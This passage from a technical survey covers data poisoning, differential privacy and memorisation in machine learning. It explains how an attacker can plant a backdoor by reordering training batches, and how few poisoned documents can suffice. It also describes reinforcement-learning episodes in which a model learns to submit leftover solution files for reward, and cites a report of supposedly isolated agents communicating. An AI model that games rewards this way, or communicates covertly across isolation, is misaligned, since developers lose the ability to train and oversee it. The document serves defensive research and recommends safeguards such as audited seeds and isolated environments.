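These figures come from the best point in each training run. For the image models trained on sorted samples, that was the first pass over the data, while the attacker was still collecting losses. After that pass, their accuracy was close to guessing. Interfering with only one pass could also set training back, in the worst case for more than 90 further passes.

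To plant a backdoor, the attacker had to control more than the order of the samples. The attacker chose unaltered images whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch, repeating some samples and leaving out others. With access to the model, the most effective trigger worked on 91% of test images, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoning. Without access, it worked on 49% to 68%, depending on the batch size. A weaker trigger often did little better than chance.

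Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. A developer could commit to a secret random seed before collecting the data, derive every batch from it and record which samples each batch contained. An auditor could later repeat the selection and detect any reordering, repetition or omission. This prevents an attacker from adapting the order to the samples or their losses, but poisoned samples can still do harm in a random order.

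Certificates based on shards or intervals assume that the sample order stays the same when the data change, so a fixed seed suits them. DP-SGD's guarantee relies on observers not knowing which samples entered each batch, so the seed must stay secret from anyone it is meant to protect against. Its privacy accounting also assumes random selection, so it would not apply if batches were chosen by loss.

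### Episodes that share an environment

In reinforcement learning, a sample is an episode: the model attempts a task, often with software tools, and receives a reward. Developers usually run many episodes at once and treat them as independent. A shared environment can link them in several ways:

- **Files:** one episode leaves a solution in a shared folder, and another copies it.
- **Caches:** one episode stores a modified software package, and later episodes install it.
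- **Network access:** episodes exchange information through a server or website that they can all reach.
- **Persistent state:** one episode changes a database or leaves a program running, and the next starts from there.

Suppose a model writes a correct program in one episode and saves it in a shared folder. In the next episode, it finds the file, submits it and earns the full reward. Training then makes the model more likely to search for leftover files, although the developer wanted to reward programming. If the first episode had contained someone's confidential document, the model could have copied it into the record of the second. Clipping each episode's gradient wouldn't limit the document's influence to one episode's share, because removing the first episode would also change the second. Rewards that depend on a group of answers also link episodes, even when their environments are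 separate.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had communicated with one another.

To prevent such links, the program can start every episode from the same read-only image of a computer and destroy the working copy afterwards. Each episode needs its own writable storage, caches and access credentials. The program should block network access or give each episode its own simulated copy of any outside services. The grader should run outside the environment and keep nothing between episodes. A developer can test this by planting a unique string in one episode and searching for it in the others, though finding nothing doesn't prove isolation.

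Later episodes still depend on earlier ones through the model's parameters, but DP-SGD's privacy accounting already allows for this. It requires only that, given the current parameters, one person's data does not affect anyone else's episodes.

### A checklist for the whole pipeline

A developer who wants a stated guarantee to apply to the whole system can check these conditions in order:

1. The guarantee names its unit in the data as collected, before any filtering, splitting or packing.
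2. Every filter treats units separately under a fixed rule, or the developer has included its effect on other units in the guarantee.
3. The tokenizer, the quality filter and any starting model come from data outside the guarantee's scope, or have guarantees of their own that count towards the total.
4. The program selects and orders batches as the proof assumes, and an auditor can verify this.
5. Within a training step, each unit affects only its own gradient, and reinforcement-learning episodes share no files, caches, network services or lasting state.
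6. The training code carries out the clipping, noise, voting or separation that the proof describes.
7. The total includes every run on protected data that helped to choose the settings or the final model.
8. Anything released or used after training, including scores, selected datasets and output filters, depends on protected data only through results that the guarantee already covers.

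## How much influence learning needs

A developer could satisfy every item on this checklist by giving each sample so little influence that the model learned almost nothing. How much influence samples need depends on how often the things the model should learn occur in its data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proves that when many kinds of case occur only once or twice, single samples must determine some of a classifier's answers, or it will make more errors than necessary.

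### Cases that occur only once

Feldman measures memorisation as a sample's influence on the model's answer to that same sample:

mem(i) = Pr[correct label for xᵢ after training with sample i] − Pr[correct label for xᵢ after training without it].

A value near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because it trained on that sample. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The data contain many kinds of case, such as one bird species photographed in foliage, and all cases of one kind have the same label.
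- The learner knows roughly how frequencies are spread, but not how common any particular kind is.
- For many kinds, the learner can't work out the label from other kinds.
- What the model learns from one sample carries over to other cases of the same kind.

In its simplest form, the bound is

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of single samples the model gets wrong),

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

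A "single sample" is the only one of its kind among the n training samples, α is the frequency of a kind, and E averages over kinds. The ratio τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that occurs exactly once in training. Each single sample that the model gets wrong therefore adds τ₁, on average, to its error rate on future cases. The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that occur twice or more.

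In an example based on one of Feldman's, a model is trained on 1,000 samples. Half of all cases come from 500 uncommon kinds, and the other half come from 500,000 very rare kinds.

| | Uncommon kinds | Very rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Kinds expected exactly once in training | 184 | 500 |
| Share of future cases from those kinds | 18.4% | 0.05% |

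With two equally likely labels, a learner that memorises everything has an error of about 34%, because it still has to guess on kinds it has never seen. A learner that ignores single samples has an error of about 43%. Nearly all the benefit of memorising single samples comes from the 184 uncommon kinds. But the learner can't tell an uncommon kind from a very rare one when each has occurred only once, so it has to memorise all 684 of them. About 500 people's samples then leave a trace in the model for almost no gain in accuracy.

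Real collections have a smoother spread of frequencies, often close to Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. If there are ten labels and the model only guesses on those samples, its error rises by about 7 percentage points above the best possible 15%. This increase almost disappears if no kinds have frequencies near 1/n, because the single samples then come from kinds too rare to affect the error much.

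The argument also applies to wrong labels. If a single sample's label is more likely to be right than any other label, the best strategy is to learn it, even though some of these labels will be wrong. An attacker can exploit this by supplying the only sample of its kind.

Differential privacy limits memorisation directly. With ten equally likely labels, a private model can give the correct label for a single sample with a probability of at most

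e^ε/10 + δ.

Ignoring δ, the limit is 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2. In the Zipf example, privacy adds at least 6 percentage points of error at ε = 1 and 2 points at ε = 2. Above ε = 2.3, the limit exceeds 100% and the theorem no longer implies any added error, so it can't by itself explain why a ten-class model loses accuracy at ε = 8. When a question has more possible answers, the limit stays below 100% at larger values of ε. With a million equally likely answers, it reaches 100% only at ε = 13.8.

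### Tests on images and text

In 2020, Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on standard image collections, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. As Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis explain in *SoK*, their survey of memorisation research, Feldman and Zhang trained models on random subsets and compared those trained with a given sample to those trained without it. Each run provided information about many samples, so hundreds or a few thousand runs were enough, whereas retraining once for every deleted sample would have been far too slow.

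Feldman reports that the memorised images were a mixture of mislabelled pictures, outliers and correctly labelled but unusual pictures. Removing them made the models significantly less accurate. As the theory predicts, the researchers also found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the model much worse at the test image but hardly affected other test images.

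Later researchers found that many samples in large text collections also have an outsized effect on a few test samples. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied the theory to language tasks using influence functions, which estimate without retraining the effect of deleting a sample. *SoK* warns that these estimates often correlate poorly with the actual effect of deletion in deep networks, so experiments that retrain the model are stronger evidence. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare features also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

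One objection is that in some experiments regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely, made a network worse at learning random labels without much affecting its accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted their real training data almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on test data, so they were still memorising. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes later proofs that a learner must memorise single samples, but says it is unclear how closely their idealised settings resemble typical datasets.

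### The lethal dose conjecture

If a model can learn something from very few samples, an attacker may need very few to teach it something false. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures a limit on how many poisoned samples any defence can tolerate. If even the most data-efficient learner needs at least n clean samples to answer a particular input accurately, then no defence given N samples can answer that input accurately when more than on the order of N/n of them are poisoned.

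A defence might reach this limit by voting among shards. A developer can divide N samples into roughly N/n shards of about n samples each, just enough to train a model that is usually right about the input. To change the result of the vote, an attacker then has to corrupt a fixed fraction of the models, which takes a number of samples proportional to N/n.

Labels that follow no pattern illustrate why a defence can't do much better. If a kind of case has frequency α, the learner needs about 1/α samples to see it once, so n is about 1/α. A dataset of N samples contains about αN, or N/n, honest examples of that kind. An attacker who adds the same number with a different label creates a tie, and nothing in the data shows which label is right. Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for several idealised problems, including memorisation of this sort, but not for learning in general.

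In a dataset of a million samples, a pattern that takes 100 samples to learn could still be learned despite on the order of 10,000 poisoned samples. A fact stated in four samples could withstand only about four poisoned ones. Dividing the data into 500 shards and training a model on each wouldn't protect that fact, because at most four of the models would be trained on it and the rest would outvote them. A developer who wants to protect rare facts from poisoning needs outside information about which sources to trust.

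The conjecture concerns the best possible defence, and ordinary training can be much weaker. A defence at the conjectured limit would tolerate more poison as clean data accumulated, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents still worked after the training data grew about 43-fold.

### A minimum amount of noise

Feldman's argument applies to any private learner. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) derived a limit specifically for DP-SGD in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*. They consider a single pass over shuffled data divided into M batches, so each sample contributes to exactly one update. The observer sees every noisy update and knows the clipped gradients of all other samples.

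By subtracting those gradients, the observer obtains M readings of random noise. If the sample was in the data, one reading also contains its gradient, which raises that reading by 1/σ standard deviations when the gradient has the maximum length C. The largest of M purely random readings is typically no more than about √(2 ln M). If 1/σ is larger than that, the sample's reading tends to stand out. Ertan and van Dijk prove that at least one of the following must hold:

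σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or

false-positive rate + false-negative rate ≤ 1/2 + 1/(2√(4π ln M)) for some test.

The second line omits a correction that is tiny for large M. Guessing would give a total of 1. For CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, M is 390 and the threshold for σ is 0.29. At that noise level, an observer who looks only at the largest reading can detect the sample about 55% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 10%. Selecting samples independently instead of shuffling them gives the same threshold but a weaker limit on the observer's errors.

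Reaching the threshold doesn't make training private. For the same CIFAR-10 run, ε computed with a numerical accountant was at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25. The noise still made the model much less accurate. The table shows test accuracy after 25 passes, with σ set to the threshold for each batch size.

| Batch size | σ | Ordinary training | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
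| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

Ertan and van Dijk chose most of the training settings for ordinary training and reused them for DP-SGD, so better tuning might narrow these gaps. Ordinary training also does worse with the largest batches, because 25 passes over the data then contain far fewer updates.

Ertan and van Dijk conclude that enlarging the dataset doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the threshold for σ falls so slowly as the dataset grows. With batches of 256, it is about 0.24 for 1.3 million images and still 0.17 for 5.8 billion image-text pairs. But accuracy depends mainly on the noise-batch ratio, σ/B, rather than on σ alone. If a developer doubles both the dataset and the batch size, the number of updates per pass (M) and the threshold stay the same, while the ratio halves. VaultGemma, which was trained with huge batches, used σ = 0.614, well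 above the threshold of about 0.22 for its roughly 24,500 updates per pass. The theorem therefore rules out very small values of σ, but not accurate private models. Ertan and van Dijk say that private learning remains feasible, and they attribute the limit to the assumption that an observer sees every update.

### False statements about rare facts

A private language model that hasn't learned a fact could in principle leave it out. Ramesh and colleagues found that such models often write something false instead. They relate this to a theorem by Kalai and Vempala, in which the rate of false statements is at least roughly

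(share of facts that occur exactly once in training) − (miscalibration).

Miscalibration is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies. As in Feldman's theorem, the things that occur only once set the limit, but here miscalibration can reduce errors if it makes the model favour facts it has seen. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with a toy model that predicted each word from the one before. It learned from 200 samples of 2,000 true statements, out of 25,000 possible ones. Repeating some of the training facts modestly reduced the rate of false statements, while privacy noise steadily increased it.

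The table shows the average percentage of correct claims when larger models wrote encyclopedia articles.

| Model | AI topics | Science topics | Older Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

On science topics, VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2, although GPT-2 predates the articles in that test and VaultGemma had probably trained on them. A language model judged the claims, often differently from people. But human annotators who checked 30 articles on AI topics also found more unsupported claims from a privately fine-tuned model than from an ordinary one.

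Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must recur for a model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that occurred once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 occurrences per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even with 60.

The small dataset is a more likely cause of this failure than the definition of differential privacy alone. If each sentence is one unit, the guarantee at ε = 13 allows a single occurrence to raise the probability of the right answer about 440,000-fold. If the invented facts were the only training data, each pass contained 580 sentences, far too few to average out the noise. A large corpus should therefore need fewer repetitions, but the experiment doesn't show how many it would need.

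### Who loses accuracy

Limits on influence tend to reduce accuracy more for groups with less data or more varied cases. Feldman calculated the loss of accuracy for classifiers with ten labels and Zipf frequencies. If no sample can raise the chance of a correct answer to its own input by more than 50 percentage points, these classifiers lose as much accuracy as they would under differential privacy at ε = 1.8 with a negligible δ.

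| Kinds of case in the group | Training samples | Best possible error | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If the groups in the first two rows share one model, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy as the larger group, although the same rule applies to every sample. The larger group's error increases by a greater proportion, almost doubling, because it starts much lower.

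In 2019, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that differential privacy reduced accuracy more for less well represented groups, as predicted. Hooker and colleagues found that compressing models, which also limits memorisation, had a similar effect. Feldman suggests evening out the losses in accuracy by giving some groups a weaker privacy setting, but the people with the least data would then also have less privacy.

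### Secrets that occur many times

Limiting the influence of single samples can also protect too little. If a password appears in 40 messages, deleting any one of them barely changes the model, so each message has almost no measured influence, even though the model may have memorised the password. *SoK* reports an argument that this insensitivity to duplicates makes the deletion test suitable for measuring how well a model memorises rare data. The same insensitivity means the test can miss a secret that appears in several samples.

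*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown et al., 2022) argues that private information in language often has no clear boundary. Several people may share a secret and discuss it in different words across many conversations. Whether repeating the secret is acceptable depends on who is speaking to whom, which can't be determined by counting how often it appears.

A guarantee for each document can therefore keep a model from learning a useful fact that occurs in few documents, yet fail to stop it from revealing a secret that occurs in many. At ε = 1 per document, the confidential price in the earlier example has almost no formal protection because it occurs in forty emails. If a useful medical fact occurs in three public papers, the same guarantee lets training raise its probability by a factor of at most e³, or about 20, ignoring δ, which may be too little for the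 model to learn it.

### Ways to need less influence

With more data, a kind of case that appeared only once may appear again. In Feldman's calculations for 5,000 kinds of case, raising the number of samples from 10,000 to 50,000 reduced the added error from 3.5 points to 1.5. But with 25,000 kinds, the added error at 50,000 samples was still 3.1 points. New data often bring new kinds of case, and many personal or local facts will still occur only once. Larger batches reduce noise but don't make any fact more common in the data.

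Pretraining on public data weakens one of Feldman's assumptions, because a pretrained model can correctly predict more labels without having seen them. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning in how well GPT-J retained facts from pretraining. However, a model must still learn any fact that appears only in the protected data from those data, and GPT-J learned little or nothing from private fine-tuning about AI products released after its pretraining. The public data used for pretraining also get no privacy protection.

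With retrieval, a single document can strongly influence the answers given to users who are allowed to read it, without the model memorising it. This doesn't help when the system should learn from a document without revealing it to the person asking. Retrieval with differential privacy might help here, but Ramesh and colleagues note that the privacy guarantee is hard to maintain over many queries, and they leave open whether the method would reduce false statements. Rare facts also remain easy to poison, because a false document may be the only one the search finds.

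A wider privacy unit, such as all of a project's emails, protects repeated secrets better, but Feldman's argument then applies to projects instead of emails. Information found in only one project counts as a single sample, however many times its members wrote it down, so it can have only a little influence on the model. Training separate parameters for the project avoids this loss for its members, but the developer must know which emails belong to the project, and copies outside it remain unprotected.
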